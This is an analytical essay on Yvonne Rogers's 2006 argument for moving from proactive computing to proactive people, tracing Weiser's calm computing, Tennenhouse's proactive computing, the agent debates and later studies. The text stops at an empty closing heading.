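# Yvonne Rogers's case against calm and proactive computing, and its bearing on AI

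## Calm and proactive computing before 2006

Yvonne Rogers is a researcher in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers and how to design computers for them. In *Moving on from Weiser’s Vision of Calm Computing* (2006), she proposed a new direction for ubiquitous computing, the effort to build computers into everyday objects and places. She wanted a shift "from proactive computing to proactive people," in which designers would stop trying to make surroundings that do things for people and instead make technology that involves people more actively in what they already do.

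Her paper questioned two older ideas, calm computing and proactive computing. They came from different authors, who had different machines in mind.

### Weiser's disappearing computers

Mark Weiser, the chief technologist of Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), coined the term "ubiquitous computing" in the late 1980s. In *The Computer for the 21st Century* (1991), he observed that people stop noticing what they have learned well, as when a reader takes in a street sign without being aware of reading it. People had also stopped noticing electric motors. A factory in 1900 ran dozens of machines off one large engine, while a typical car in 1991 contained 22 small motors that its driver had no reason to think about. People still had to sit down at a personal computer and give it their attention.

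Weiser expected hundreds of networked computers in every room, in three sizes: "tabs" like sticky notes, "pads" like sheets of paper and "boards" like blackboards. Few would need to be intelligent, because a computer that can detect only which room it is in can still adapt usefully. At PARC, researchers wore badges that broadcast their identity by infrared, so that a door could open for the right wearer and a telephone call could ring wherever someone was in the building.

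Weiser illustrated life among such machines with a day in the life of Sal, whom Rogers calls an executive single mother. Sal wakes to the smell of coffee, which her alarm clock offered when it sensed she was about to wake. She mumbled "yes", one of the two words the clock recognises; the other is "no". Some of her windows show electronic traces of the neighbours' comings and goings, and others show that her children got up 15 and 20 minutes ago. She reads the news on paper and circles a quotation, which her pen sends to her office. On the drive to work, a display warns her of a slowdown ahead and marks a new food shop on a side street, so she leaves the road for a cup of coffee. At her desk she keeps copies of a colleague's screens in view, too small to read, and feels in touch with his work when she notices them change. When he mentions a woman she can't place, Sal searches for recent meetings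 with more than six people new to her and finds the name.

In this story, sometimes the machines take the initiative and sometimes Sal does. The clock starts the exchange but waits for her answer. The office machines begin preparing to log her in when she enters the building, but finish only when she reaches her room. Sal herself chooses the exit and defines the search, and on her first day in the job she programmed the signal that tells her when the office coffee is fresh.

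Weiser also warned that hundreds of networked sensors in every room could "make totalitarianism up to now seem like sheerest anarchy". As a remedy, he proposed designing cryptography into these systems from the outset.

### Calm technology

Five years later, Weiser and his PARC colleague John Seely Brown named this ideal "calm technology". Personal computers had thrived on the excitement of interaction, but computers cannot all be exciting at once if they are everywhere. In *The Coming Age of Calm Technology*, Weiser and Brown (1996) therefore asked for designs that leave people "serene and in control".

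Their account distinguishes the centre of attention from its periphery, which is whatever a person is attuned to without attending to it. A driver does not listen to the engine, yet notices at once when it makes an odd noise. Calm technology moves easily between the two. People can keep track of far more things at the periphery than at the centre, and bringing one of them to the centre lets them act on it.

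Their best-known example, which contains no computer, is an eight-foot plastic string that the artist Natalie Jeremijenko hung from a small motor in a ceiling at PARC. She wired the motor to a network cable so that each passing bit made it twitch. The string stirred every few seconds when the network was quiet, and whirled with a characteristic noise when it was busy. People in the surrounding offices could see and hear how busy the network was without looking up from their work.

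Weiser and Brown's one condition for calm technology was that the individual, "not the environment", must decide what moves between the edge and the centre of attention. They did not want everything to be calm, and gave the example of a calm video game, which they said would get little use.

### Tennenhouse's proactive computers

David Tennenhouse had run the information technology office of DARPA, the US military's research agency, before moving to Intel. In *Proactive Computing*, Tennenhouse (2000) estimated that the world would deploy more than eight billion processors that year, and that only about 150 million of them, or 2%, would go into the laptops, desktops and servers on which computer science had concentrated. The rest would be embedded in other objects and would interact more with the physical world than with people. People cannot operate such machines one by one once the machines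 outnumber them by a hundred or a thousand to one.

He divided the research agenda into three parts. "Getting physical" meant connecting computers to their surroundings through sensors, which measure things, and actuators, which change them. "Getting real" meant responding faster than a person could, as antilock brakes already did. "Getting out" meant removing people from moment-to-moment operation.

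Some of his examples show what the machines would do unprompted. A sensor that detects something of interest might send a small program into the network to change what neighbouring sensors measure. A control system might run simulations ahead of the process it governs to predict its behaviour. Software agents, possibly millions per user, would negotiate with one another on their users' behalf.

Tennenhouse wanted people to be "above the loop", in "supervisory and policy-making roles". They would set the objectives and constraints, and the machines would settle the details within them. He wanted technology that kept agents under human control, but he offered no design for it. He left to future research the question of how someone should supervise thousands of machines that react faster than their supervisor, and he placed delegation, safety and accountability outside the scope of the article.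 Three years later, Want, Pering and Tennenhouse (2003) listed seven principles of proactive computing, including anticipation. They again stressed systems that people supervise, rather than systems that people control directly or that run entirely by themselves.

Tennenhouse's proposal was mostly about roads, vehicles, buildings and robots. The term "proactive computing" later took on a more domestic sense. Rogers applies it to programming computers "to take the initiative to act on people’s behalf", and one of her examples of the field's ambitions is a fridge that detects when milk is missing and messages its owner near the grocery store. Lee (2026), in a survey also called *Proactive Computing*, credits Tennenhouse with a call for systems that "anticipate our needs and take action on our behalf", but that phrase does not occur in the 2000 article. Lee defines a proactive system as one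 that infers a person's situation, anticipates needs or risks, and begins to inform or act before anyone asks, which is close to Rogers's sense.

### Attention and initiative

Calm describes where a technology sits in someone's attention, and proactivity describes who starts the action, so a technology can have either property, both or neither. The string in the PARC ceiling is calm but not proactive, since it only displays the network traffic and leaves any response to people. A switch that automatically turns off the light in an empty room is both. A reminder that pops up on a screen because its owner has walked into the library is proactive but not calm, because it interrupts them. An ordinary video game is neither, since the player starts it and it then absorbs their attention.

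Researchers who wanted proactive systems knew that such systems would not automatically be calm. Oulasvirta and Salovaara, of the Helsinki Institute for Information Technology, treated minimizing interruptions as a precondition for people to adopt proactive systems. They found that existing approaches to minimizing interruptions rested on differing assumptions about human cognition.

Weiser himself had mixed views on whether computers should take the initiative. In a talk titled *Does Ubiquitous Computing Need Interface Agents?*, Weiser (1992) attacked the idea of the computer as a well-trained butler that watches its owner and learns what they need. If a pilot were at risk of a collision, he said, an agent would call out "collision, collision, go right and down", while ubiquitous computing would keep the surrounding airspace visible in the background, so that the pilot would no more fly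 into another aircraft than walk into a wall. His slogan was "when I want your help I'll ask for it". Yet he also complained that the agent idea did not go far enough, and preferred an "anticipatory computer, that needs no commands". He granted that an agent might be the better model for filtering information.

Much of Weiser's objection, then, was to machines that make themselves conspicuous. By 1996, in *Open House*, he was happy to imagine a computer that picks his waking music according to the day's appointments. The choice "offers a point of view, nothing more" (Weiser, 1996), and he could ignore it. He also argued there that people are often smarter when they have less to think about. An accomplished pianist, for example, thinks about the music rather than the notes.

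### Context-aware computing and ambient intelligence

Two research programmes tried to give computers the information they would need to make people's surroundings helpful. One was context-aware computing, which covers systems that sense place, time, person or activity and choose information or actions accordingly. An early example, comMotion, tracked its user's location and gave a spoken alert when they drove or cycled past a shop that sold groceries they needed.

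A system can sense its context without acting on it. In *Context-Aware Computing Applications*, Schilit, Adams and Want (1994) classified context-aware software by whether it supplies information or carries out a command, and by whether it does so manually or automatically. In one of their designs, a menu listed the nearest printers first and the user chose among them. Another design acted automatically, but it followed a rule that a user had written beforehand. Someone had attached a location badge to the office coffee maker, and a computer crowed like a rooster whenever anybody made coffee.

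Ambient intelligence means surroundings equipped to predict what people need and respond to it, such as an entertainment system that changes the television channel before the viewer reaches for the remote. Rogers notes that it overlaps with calm computing, but it depends much more on guessing correctly what somebody wants.

Large projects pursued these aims. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, the European Community's Disappearing Computer initiative funded many studies of how to spread information technology through everyday objects and settings. MIT ran the Oxygen project, and the Georgia Institute of Technology's Aware Home was one of several attempts at a "smart home". Rogers describes the shared hope as an environment that would adapt to people's comfort, moods and need for information as they walked into a room, made a gesture or spoke.

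In *The Human Experience*, Abowd, Mynatt and Rodden (2002), leaders in the field, cited working applications such as call forwarding, car navigation and handheld tour guides. Nearly all of these relied on knowing who someone was and where. They also imagined a home that would detect when an elderly resident departed from a usually active morning routine. But they acknowledged that it was difficult to work out what a person was doing, and even harder to work out why.

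### The debates between Shneiderman and Maes

The debate over who should take the initiative was at least as old as these projects. Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland and Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory argued about it at two conferences in early 1997, and a magazine printed excerpts as *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (1997). Shneiderman later wrote in *Human-Centered AI*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology, that the disagreement began with "the question of control".

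Shneiderman defended direct manipulation, his term for interfaces in which people point at visible objects, see results at once and can reverse what they did. He showed a chart of 4,700 young offenders, plotted by age and by how long officials had taken to decide on a treatment plan. The rules allowed 25 days, but many cases had taken much longer. His team mistook some odd lines on the chart for a bug, but the lines represented a group of people brought in on the same day, in one county, on the same drugs charge. He argued that nobody could have programmed an agent to look for that pattern, while people could spot it by eye in a tenth of a second. He also argued that people who feel in control of a tool will take responsibility for what they do with it.

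Maes replied that such displays were no longer enough. She argued that the Web was too large and disorderly to chart, that most of its users had no training, and that overloaded people delegate. Her agents were programs that learned a user's interests and acted without being told to. One looked ahead through the links on a web page for topics its user liked. Another sold second-hand goods. The owner of a CD could set it to ask $12, accept no less than $9 and spend up to two months trying to sell the CD.

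Maes and Shneiderman agreed on more than the billing suggested. Maes said that agents complement good interfaces but cannot replace them, and that users "must never feel out of control". Shneiderman conceded "half a point" on adaptive software, provided it worked beneath a predictable interface, as engine controls do under the bonnet of a car. Maes attributed much of the remaining difference to Shneiderman's work with trained professionals and orderly data. Both argued mainly from demonstrations and analogies, and Shneiderman ended by calling for studies of real users doing real tasks.

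An audience member asked about cockpits and medical systems. Maes said she had deliberately chosen uses in which mistakes matter little, because it would be very hard to build agents that are always right. Shneiderman answered that operators who cannot predict what an automatic system will do switch it off in an emergency.

Maes also responded to critics, chiefly the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, who had complained that agents make their users dumb. "To some extent it's true," she said, just as someone who never repairs a car never learns how. She did not mind that, as long as a mechanic was always available, because she wanted to learn about other things instead. Her answer is fair for car repair, where people know what they have handed over, but less obviously so for software that takes over remembering, selecting and deciding in the background, where they may not know.

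## The argument of the 2006 paper

Rogers shared the worry about what people lose when they hand tasks over to machines, but she began with the more practical complaint that, fifteen years after Weiser described Sal's morning, researchers had built very little that resembled it. She blamed "intractable computational and ethical problems" and argued separately for each kind. Either argument could hold without the other; for example, a machine that guessed people's wishes perfectly might still be bad for them.

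### Feasibility

The computational argument runs roughly as follows:

1. What people do each day, and why, when and how they do it, varies too much for a computer to model well.
2. A computer that acts for someone has to infer correctly what that person wants at that moment.
3. Such computers will often be wrong, and people will forgive them less readily than they forgive one another.
4. So systems that act for people will succeed only in highly constrained settings.

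The evidence for the first premise is an ethnography, a study in which a researcher observes people closely in their own surroundings. Salvador and Anderson's *Practical Considerations of Context for Context Based Systems* (2003) describes two days that Salvador, an Intel researcher, spent following "Bob", a 57-year-old retired family therapist with early Alzheimer's disease.

Much of their analysis concerns one item on Bob's handwritten to-do list, "Call Marsha". Bob read it, wondered who Marsha was and went through his post until he found a card from her. He reread the card, found no telephone number and fetched the phone book. Her surname was common, so he searched by her address, thinking the entry was probably under her husband's name. When that failed, he decided to write to her. He made a note on the envelope, highlighted the note so that he would see it, and put the envelope back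 in the pile. He had already called Marsha, and she had thanked him for it in the grocery store the day before.

A computer that offered Marsha's number as soon as Bob picked up the list would have acted too early, because he wanted to read her card again first. Salvador and Anderson concluded that context is "subtle, fluid and idiosyncratic", and that a system cannot know it except in the most constrained situations. Rogers repeats their three adjectives. She refers to studies of people ranging from Alzheimer's patients to "high-powered professionals", but cites only this one. It is weak evidence for a claim about everybody, although Salvador and Anderson argue that Bob's illness merely made visible a reliance on context that everyone shares.

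Their account also mixes two obstacles. Sometimes the computer would have lacked information that existed. A record of Bob's first call, for example, would have kept Marsha off the list. At other times there might have been nothing yet to know. When Bob's notebook moved from the floor to the breakfast table, he might have been about to start on the list or vacuum the floor, or he might not have made up his mind. Rogers does not separate these cases. Only the unformed intention supports a permanent limit on what computers can infer, because better records cannot reveal what Bob has not yet decided.

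Rogers anticipates the reply that better sensors will help. She writes that location technologies of the time were often imprecise, but that even with accurate data, interpreting it and acting on it in real time would take "Herculean efforts".

Rogers's example of how little the field had achieved is BlueEyes, an IBM project to build computers that could "see" and "feel" as people do. IBM wanted them to work out someone's physical, emotional or informational state and then do what that person expected. One result on the project's website was a television that switched on when somebody made eye contact with it. Rogers imagines someone who looks up from a book, stares into space and finds that the television has come on.

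Rogers predicts this annoyance but reports no trial of the television. How much such mistakes matter also depends on their consequences and how easily people can undo them; the BlueEyes television would at least switch off on command. People accept some machines that act without being asked, such as the supermarket doors, taps and toilets Rogers mentions, which respond to movement. These fit her conclusion, because someone who walks up to a supermarket door nearly always wants it open. She also grants that simple systems can remind people of things or make recommendations at useful moments.

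### Desirability

Her other argument supposes that the technical problems have gone away:

1. If computers planned, remembered and decided for people, people might become worse at doing these things themselves.
2. Designers would have to decide which activities people still controlled.
3. The computers would have to watch people closely, and the people they watched most closely might have the least say in it.
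4. So a system that worked might still be undesirable.

Rogers poses the first point as a question and cites no study of it. She compares Sal to the landed aristocracy of Victorian England, whose servants did everything invisibly. The comparison illustrates dependence but doesn't show that it harms anyone's mind. cs4fn's *If you go Down to the Woods Today*, an account of her ideas for a general audience, gives the pocket calculator as an example. People with calculators do harder sums faster, and many cannot do them without one. Whether that counts as a loss depends on how often they need to manage without the calculator, a question Maes also left open in the comparison with car repair.

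Rogers's own work on sensors gave her stronger support for her argument about control. Rogers and Muller observed in *A framework for designing sensor-based interactions to promote exploration and reflection* that "sensor control often displaces user control", so that people cannot control parts of a system or do not know how to.

Rogers's example of surveillance is a real residential care home that researchers had fitted with monitoring equipment. Patients and caregivers wore badges, and switches registered when the room doors opened and closed. Load sensors under the beds tracked residents' weight over time, because a steady loss or gain might be a sign of trouble. The sensors could also indicate whether someone was sleeping badly, and a sudden large increase in weight would suggest that a second person had got into the bed. Rogers asks whether a family should receive information they could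 use to infer that a grandmother had spent the night with another patient. She thinks the researchers meant well but were naive about the residents' privacy and self-respect.

This case differs from the worry about dependence because the beds did not act on anyone's behalf. They gave information to other people, who decided what to do. It also shows why better technology would not settle the matter, since a system that drew more accurate conclusions from the same readings would remove the feasibility objection but expose the residents further.

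Rogers is ambivalent about how important privacy is. The care home is her most vivid example of harm, yet she complains that privacy has dominated discussion of the human side of ubiquitous computing, leaving too little attention for learning and thinking. In her conclusion, she hopes that privacy's "hefty weight" on the field will be reduced.

### Proactive people

Much context-aware research aimed to compensate for the limits of human attention, memory and decision-making. One approach, augmented cognition, began in military research and set out to address "biases and deficits" in people's thinking. Rogers preferred to start from what people already do well and help them do more of it. She took the idea of "amplification systems" from the psychologist Jerome Bruner. These are systems that people can connect themselves to if they have the right skills.

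Rogers wanted designers to put together limited sets of sensors, handheld devices and shared displays for a particular purpose and place, rather than try to fill every room with computers. In a vineyard, for example, such a set could help growers decide when to spray or pick the grapes. She thought scientists, teachers and doctors should be able to assemble and adapt these sets without "an army of computer scientists", and should understand them well enough to stay in control. Some of the tools should be exciting, or even uncomfortable, so that people think about what they are doing with them. Rogers kept Weiser's principle that computers should appear when needed and disappear when not, but she objected to making calm the field's main goal.

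She calls this more modest programme "weak" UbiComp, by analogy with AI. The philosopher John Searle described strong AI as the view that a suitably programmed computer "really is a mind". Rogers defines weak AI as software that performs specific reasoning tasks, not necessarily as humans do. In her account, strong AI failed and weak AI revived the field. She argues that "strong" UbiComp, which tried to make surroundings smart enough to act for people, was failing in the same way, and that tools for specific activities could rescue UbiComp.

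The analogy is loose. Searle was writing about whether a program has a mind, and a house could anticipate its owner's wishes without having one. The analogy also blurs the difference between giving a machine a narrower task and leaving the task to people. Software that plans delivery routes is weak AI by Rogers's definition, yet it does the reasoning itself. The feasibility argument gives designers a reason to choose narrow tasks, which they might then automate completely. Only the desirability argument gives them a reason to leave people in charge of a task that a machine could do well.

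### Play and learning

Rogers describes three areas where the new approach had begun, and play and learning was the one for which she had the most evidence. In the Ambient Wood project, she and her colleagues set up a wireless network in a Sussex woodland and sent in pairs of 11- and 12-year-olds to find out what lived there. Each pair had a probe that measured light and moisture and showed the reading on a handheld computer. A periscope played videos of the habitat at other times of year. Hidden transmitters set off pictures and sounds as the children walked past, including the sound of a butterfly sipping nectar. Afterwards the children gathered in a tent, where a display showed all their readings on a bird's-eye view of the wood.

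The probe and the display worked particularly well together. Pairs took about 80 readings on average, and after a reading the children suggested where to go next to test a guess about what they would find there. In the tent they compared two parts of the wood and discussed why different organisms lived in each. In *Ambient wood*, Rogers, Price and colleagues (2004) concluded that this kind of exploration promoted interpretation and reflection at several levels of abstraction.

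The team ran two studies, the first with eight pairs of children and the second with twelve. In the 2006 paper Rogers describes evaluations of this and similar projects as positive and mentions "an immense sense of engagement", but she gives no figures and no comparison with an ordinary field trip. Ambient Wood therefore shows that children can use such equipment to form and test ideas, but not how much the equipment added.

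Ambient Wood also used a technique that Rogers criticises elsewhere in the paper. Its hidden transmitters detected where the children were and delivered information that the designers had chosen for that spot, much as comMotion did for drivers who passed a grocery shop. But comMotion was meant to save drivers the trouble of remembering their shopping, whereas Ambient Wood gave the children something to work out, such as an unexplained noise. A sound that came at the wrong moment also did little harm, so the designers did not need to guess the children's intentions correctly.

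Rogers asks why, if children can be highly creative with a cardboard box, all such projects go to so much trouble to give them something else. She answers by comparing the choice to one between reading a book and watching a 3D IMAX film. Neither is necessarily better, because they prompt different kinds of imagination and reflection. She adds that digital toolkits let children combine handling real objects with using digital information, which offers ways of thinking about the world that neither provides alone.

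That is a reasonable defence of variety, but it does not answer the objection, which was partly about money. The box is far cheaper, so she would need to show that children gain enough to justify the extra cost. Rogers partly concedes this when she writes that many of the pioneering projects were "technology, resource and researcher intensive" and calls for successors as cheap and easy to build as Lego kits once were. The closest example she could offer was PicoCrickets, a kit of sensors, motors, lights and small computers from the MIT Media Lab, with which children and adults could make musical sculptures or interactive jewellery. The kit is a much better fit than a specially wired wood for her idea that non-experts should assemble their own systems.

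### Science

Her second area is scientific research, where sensors were beginning to produce more data than scientists could easily use. Rogers draws on Microsoft's *2020 Science* report, in which scientists described the computing tools their fields would need. In environmental science, outdoor sensors would continuously send back measurements. Researchers would view the data together, in the laboratory or in the field, and look for patterns and anomalies. She suggests that a fuller picture might help them anticipate floods, earthquakes and volcanic eruptions.

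This part of the paper is almost entirely a forecast of what scientists could do with such tools, and Rogers reports no study of scientists using them. Her nearest working example is RoomQuake, in which researchers simulated earthquakes in a classroom. Pupils took readings from displays around the room and used them to build physical models from string and styrofoam balls. She reports that the exercise sparked much debate among the children, which is encouraging for science teaching but is little evidence of how such tools would work in professional research.

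Rogers would let machines handle data, but she thinks people should interpret it. In the section on science, she accepts that the management of large datasets can be "largely automated", provided that scientists have "windows" and "lenses" through which to examine the data and draw their own conclusions. In Ambient Wood, too, software stored and mapped the readings without asking the children.

That distinction is hard to maintain, because software that filters a stream of measurements, or marks some of them as anomalies, already influences what a scientist notices. Earlier in the paper, Rogers asks how designers should decide which activities to leave to people. The same question applies to her own proposal, and she offers no general test for answering it.

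### Changing habits

Rogers's position is weakest in the third area, where she proposed using sensors and mobile devices to help people exercise more, eat better or waste less. WaterBot, for example, was a device for the sink that played chimes and encouraging messages when someone turned off the tap. Its designers assumed that many people do not know how much water they waste, and they wanted members of a household to discuss their water use and compete with one another. Rogers described the idea but gave no results.

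Rogers describes Chick Clique, a phone application that let small groups of teenage girls compare their pedometer step counts. In a preliminary study, it made the girls more aware of their diet and exercise and led them to discuss both with their friends, but they had used it for only four days. Rogers acknowledges that people who try to give up habits often relapse, and she calls for long-term studies to test whether constant, timely feedback is what changes behaviour.

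These devices are meant to steer people, and Rogers is candid about the methods. She writes that "a constant but gentle 'nagging' mechanism" may be effective, and she counts peer pressure among Chick Clique's strengths. She also suggests that devices could present information at "critically weak moments". To help someone who is trying not to smoke in this way, a device would have to recognise when that person was about to give in. It would have to infer mood and intention, the kind of inference she had called difficult, if not impossible, a few pages earlier.

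Rogers asks how persuasive devices differ from the monitoring she criticised. She replies that with persuasive devices, the people being monitored take an active part. They read the information, interpret it and decide what to do, whereas in the care home other people did this for the residents. She also thinks privacy need not be a central concern, because a device can be controlled solely by its users and their social group, who then own the data.

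The reply does distinguish Chick Clique from the beds in the care home, because a girl who checks her own step count is in a very different position from a resident whose family receives a report on how she sleeps. But people can still be steered by data they own, since the designers choose what to measure, what counts as improvement and when to send a message. In *Chick clique*, Toscos, Faber and colleagues (2006) stated that they aimed to motivate girls "by exploiting their social desire to stay connected with their peers". Shared control also does not guarantee privacy within the group, where the friends who see a girl's numbers are the people whose opinion she cares about.

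In a small field trial in 2008, described in *Encouraging Physical Activity in Teens*, Toscos, Faber and colleagues recruited eight 13-year-old girls in three groups of close friends. The girls wore pedometers for a week, set their own daily goals and then used a phone application for two weeks. Average step counts rose for nearly all of them, although the girls entered the numbers themselves and there was no comparison group. The researchers had intended the shared counts as mutual support, but the girls treated them as a competition. One girl called the competition healthy, and another thought it was fine for two or three weeks but would start to get "cut throat" if it went on longer.

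The girls set their own goals, so they had more say than the care-home residents, and some welcomed the pressure. One described it as the good kind of peer pressure. So Rogers was right that taking part makes a difference, but it also exposed the girls to one another's judgement. Taking part could also discourage them. In the group of two, one girl gave up after eight days because her friend had entered almost nothing. To prevent this, Toscos and colleagues suggested that the application could send automatic reminders, worded so as not to nag, to anyone who forgot to enter her steps.

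## How the proposal was cited, disputed and tested

*Visions, Values, and Videos* (Nilsson, Fischer and colleagues, 2020), a study of smart homes, cited Rogers's 2006 paper as an attempt to give domestic technology new goals. It cited the paper alongside a warning from the design researcher Bill Gaver that technology moving from the office into the home might bring workplace values such as efficiency with it.

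Rogers's paper plays a larger part in Aylett and Quigley's *The Broken Dream of Pervasive Sentient Ambient Calm Invisible Ubiquitous Computing* (2015), a satirical history of the field. They wrote that until Rogers, "little had been published to effectively challenge" the assumption that computers should predict people's needs and respond automatically. They also discuss Gregory Abowd's very different view, published in 2012, that ubiquitous computing had spread so widely that it no longer needed special attention.

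Some researchers have made a similar case without citing Rogers. Hargreaves and Pereira, in *Provocative AI* (2023), object to the "silent servants" of calm computing because people set them up, forget them and go on living as before. Newer "proactive AI", such as a voice assistant that interrupts to ask whether it may raise the thermostat to save energy, still leaves its owner passive. They report a study in which people looked at storyboards of an assistant called Jay. In one, Jay overheard two friends discussing dinner and suggested recipes; in another, it detected a fire and called the fire brigade. Participants mainly wanted this kind of initiative in urgent cases, and they worried about intrusion and loss of agency. This fits Rogers's view that machines should act for people only in narrow settings, although what people expect to dislike when they see a storyboard may differ from what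 they would dislike in use.

Hargreaves and Pereira would rather have AI that provokes people to question the problem it is meant to solve. One of their examples is Energy Babble, a talking radio that mixed reports of energy use with policy news and messages recorded by neighbours. People who tried it were confused at first and sometimes frustrated that it wasn't useful, but most were positive about it. Their proposal is close to Rogers's idea of an engaging experience, but Rogers worried about what happens to people's abilities when machines take over, while Hargreaves and Pereira worry that convenient machines leave unjust and unsustainable habits unchanged.

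Rogers returned to her worry about dependence on technology in *The Changing Face of Human-Computer Interaction in the Age of Ubiquitous Computing* (2009), where she rejected "comfortable living" as the aim of the field. She now had everyday examples. Phones stored numbers that people had once memorised, and satellite navigation meant drivers didn't have to read maps. She still left open whether losing the ability to remember would matter if the technology was always available.

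The only experimental finding she offered on attention was that people who often use several media at once were worse at switching between tasks than people who seldom do, because irrelevant things distracted them more. Comparing these groups cannot show that the habit caused the difference. The finding also concerns distraction, whereas her 2006 argument was about handing a task to a machine.

### Weiser and the machines Rogers opposed

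Aylett and Quigley admired Rogers's paper but thought she was "mistaken" to use calm computing as a name for systems that anticipate people's wishes. In Weiser's scenario, the first computer Sal encounters asks whether she wants coffee. The systems Rogers attacked, they wrote, would make the coffee "whether she wanted it or not". As they read him, Weiser did not oppose engagement and only pointed out that nobody can engage with twenty devices at once.

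Weiser's own essays support them. In *The World is Not a Desktop* (1994), he described the intelligent agent as a computer "like a human being, only more obedient", and thought anything so "insidiously appealing" deserved suspicion. He argued that aeroplanes are not like birds, and that conversation between people is too full of misunderstanding to be an obvious model for using a computer. In *Open House*, Weiser recalled debating agents with Nicholas Negroponte in front of 700 people at the MIT Media Lab, where an actor dressed as a butler introduced the speakers. He found the butler fun for a while, but also "distracting and intrusive".

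Rogers, like Weiser, used servants to make her point. Weiser disliked a butler who got in the way, but Rogers objected that the invisible staff of a Victorian country house left their employers with nothing to do.

Takayama (2017), in *The motivations of ubiquitous computing*, studied Weiser's intentions through his papers at Stanford and interviews with people who had known him, including Brown, Schilit and Want. She found that he was troubled most by how personal computers took people away from one another, and she calls ubiquitous computing "the opposite of interface agents". Weiser's 1991 article has seven pages on devices and scenarios but only one paragraph on the philosophers and psychologists behind them. She thinks this made it easy for later researchers to build on the devices and overlook the motives.

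Auto Diary, an application from Weiser's circle, was very different from the machines Rogers criticised. It ran on PARC's small handheld tabs and listed where the person carrying one had been, when, and with whom. It did not interpret the events, so one person could read an entry as a meeting and another as a long lunch. In this respect it resembles the map of readings in the Ambient Wood tent more than IBM's television. It still raised the problem of surveillance, because other people in the organisation could see the record. Years before Rogers described the weight sensors under the beds in the care home, Weiser's colleague Rich Gold saw that danger and asked how smart a bed would have to be before its owner was afraid to get into it.

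Rogers can reasonably be defended. Her main target was a body of research, much of which she described as following in Weiser's footsteps. Takayama herself calls Weiser's 1991 article "an almost obligatory citation". If researchers justified anticipatory systems by citing Weiser, Rogers had reason to address the vision they cited, whatever he had meant by it. Weiser was also less consistent than his defenders suggest, since he called for an anticipatory computer in his 1992 talk against agents.

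Rogers and Weiser also disagreed about whether technology should make people think, a disagreement that does not depend on agents. Weiser wanted tools to disappear from awareness so that people would be "freed to use them without thinking" and could turn to new goals. Takayama wants designers to go further and make more use of what people do without conscious attention. Rogers, by contrast, wanted technology that would make people think about the activity in front of them.

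Aylett and Quigley are therefore right about the label, and Rogers's objections to machines that try to predict what people want apply much better to ambient intelligence than to Weiser. But she and Weiser did disagree about whether using a computer should take thought. The answer may depend on the activity. Weiser's pianist benefits from not having to think about the notes, while a child visiting a wood to find out what lives there would miss the point of the visit if the equipment made thinking unnecessary.

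### Commercial obstacles

Rogers thought Sal's world had never arrived because of computational and ethical problems, but Aylett and Quigley put much of the blame on business. Weiser imagined cheap devices that people would pick up and share like paper, but manufacturers make more money by selling each person several, so prices stay high however cheap the components become. An Apple II in 1977 cost about £2,400 in 2015 money, close to the price of a high-end MacBook Air.

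Aylett and Quigley's main example is the airport. A 2001 European Union report described an imagined traveller called Maria, who could walk through immigration without stopping while a device on her wrist handled the identity checks. But the airports Aylett and Quigley knew had filled their walls with advertising and announced gate numbers at the last moment, hoping passengers would keep shopping. For more than a year, Heathrow's Terminal 5, built in 2008, had nowhere for passengers to charge a phone. It then got sponsored "power poles" at £4,000. Aylett and Quigley concluded that nobody had a commercial case for calm computing.

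They also blamed their own discipline for judging a system mostly by how well it helps someone complete a task. That standard is a poor fit for both a display at the edge of attention and Rogers's playful experiences.

This argument rests on anecdote and doesn't replace Rogers's explanation, because a company with every incentive to build a calm house would still have to work out what someone like Bob wanted. But it raises a difficulty for her alternative. Companies already sell devices that, in Aylett and Quigley's words, "sit squarely in the centre of your attention", and one of their examples is somebody playing Candy Crush on a phone at full volume. A business that earns money from attention has little reason to prefer the kind of engagement Rogers meant, which leads people to explore and reflect.

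### Two films about dinner

Nilsson and colleagues made two short cartoons about food at home, one illustrating the "engaging" ideal and one the "calm" ideal, and showed both to 28 members of the public in six focus groups. An agency recruited the participants, who were 19 to 67 years old and all ethnically British. Each session lasted two hours, and the order of the cartoons alternated between groups.

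| | Engaging film: Paula | Calm film: Paul |
|---|---|---|
| Journey home | Takes public transport | Rides in a self-driving car |
| Choosing dinner | An app recommends meals made from local, seasonal food | A robotic assistant asks what he wants, and he picks an expensive imported fish |
| Food near or past its date | The system suggests eating or donating it, and she chooses a food bank | The assistant throws it away |
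| Delivery | She cycles to a collection point | A drone comes to the door |
| Keeping track of food | She scans each item by hand | Cameras and sensors monitor the fridge, and the system reorders |
| Cooking | She cooks | A robot cooks while he watches television |

At first, most participants strongly preferred the engaging film. They thought a life like Paul's would be dull and lonely, and a 19-year-old student said people "need to be challenged". They became less sure when they compared the films with their own routines. Few would adopt a technology that made extra work, and many welcomed convenience if it gave them time for something they valued more, such as their families.

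The communal parts of Paula's life caused the most discomfort. People were happy to give spare food away but did not want any from strangers, because they knew nothing about the strangers' kitchens or pets. One man suggested eBay-style ratings and said he would eat cheese from someone with a score of 99%, but not 60%. A woman did not want her neighbours to know whether she had taken her leftover sour cream to the food bank or put it in the bin. Like the girls who shared their step counts, these participants saw that a system meant to bring people together could also lead them to judge one another.

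Some people outside the field who had not read Rogers raised her worry about thinking. When an interviewer pointed out that she would still do the cooking if a system recommended recipes, one woman replied, "Then you're not thinking anymore, are you?" Her answer is not evidence that recipe suggestions make anyone think less well.

The study cannot show how much people value engagement, because the films differed in many other ways. Paula's film also promoted local food, less waste and neighbourliness, while Paul's featured robots, drones and an expensive fish from the other side of the world. Someone might have preferred Paula's life only because they objected to importing the fish. To isolate engagement, the researchers would have needed two films with the same food, cost and neighbours, differing only in how work was divided between person and machine. But they wanted to get people talking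 about their values, so they deliberately exaggerated both films.

The labels don't fit the films perfectly either. Paula's system takes the initiative when it tells her that food is about to expire. In the "calm" film, Paul receives messages from a virtual agent on his television, the sort of conspicuous servant that Weiser opposed. Some participants criticized that agent specifically, so they disliked the film partly for a feature that wasn't calm.

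Rogers had helped develop ContraVision, the technique of showing people two contrasting accounts of a future technology, and the researchers credit a talk she gave in 2019 with inspiring them to reframe their work. They did not fully side with her, however, and concluded that proactive technologies and proactive people can coexist, since a machine that takes over one chore may free its owner to be active elsewhere. As a caution, they noted that manufacturers sold the washing machine as a way to save labour, but the amount of housework then went up.

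### Stairs or lift

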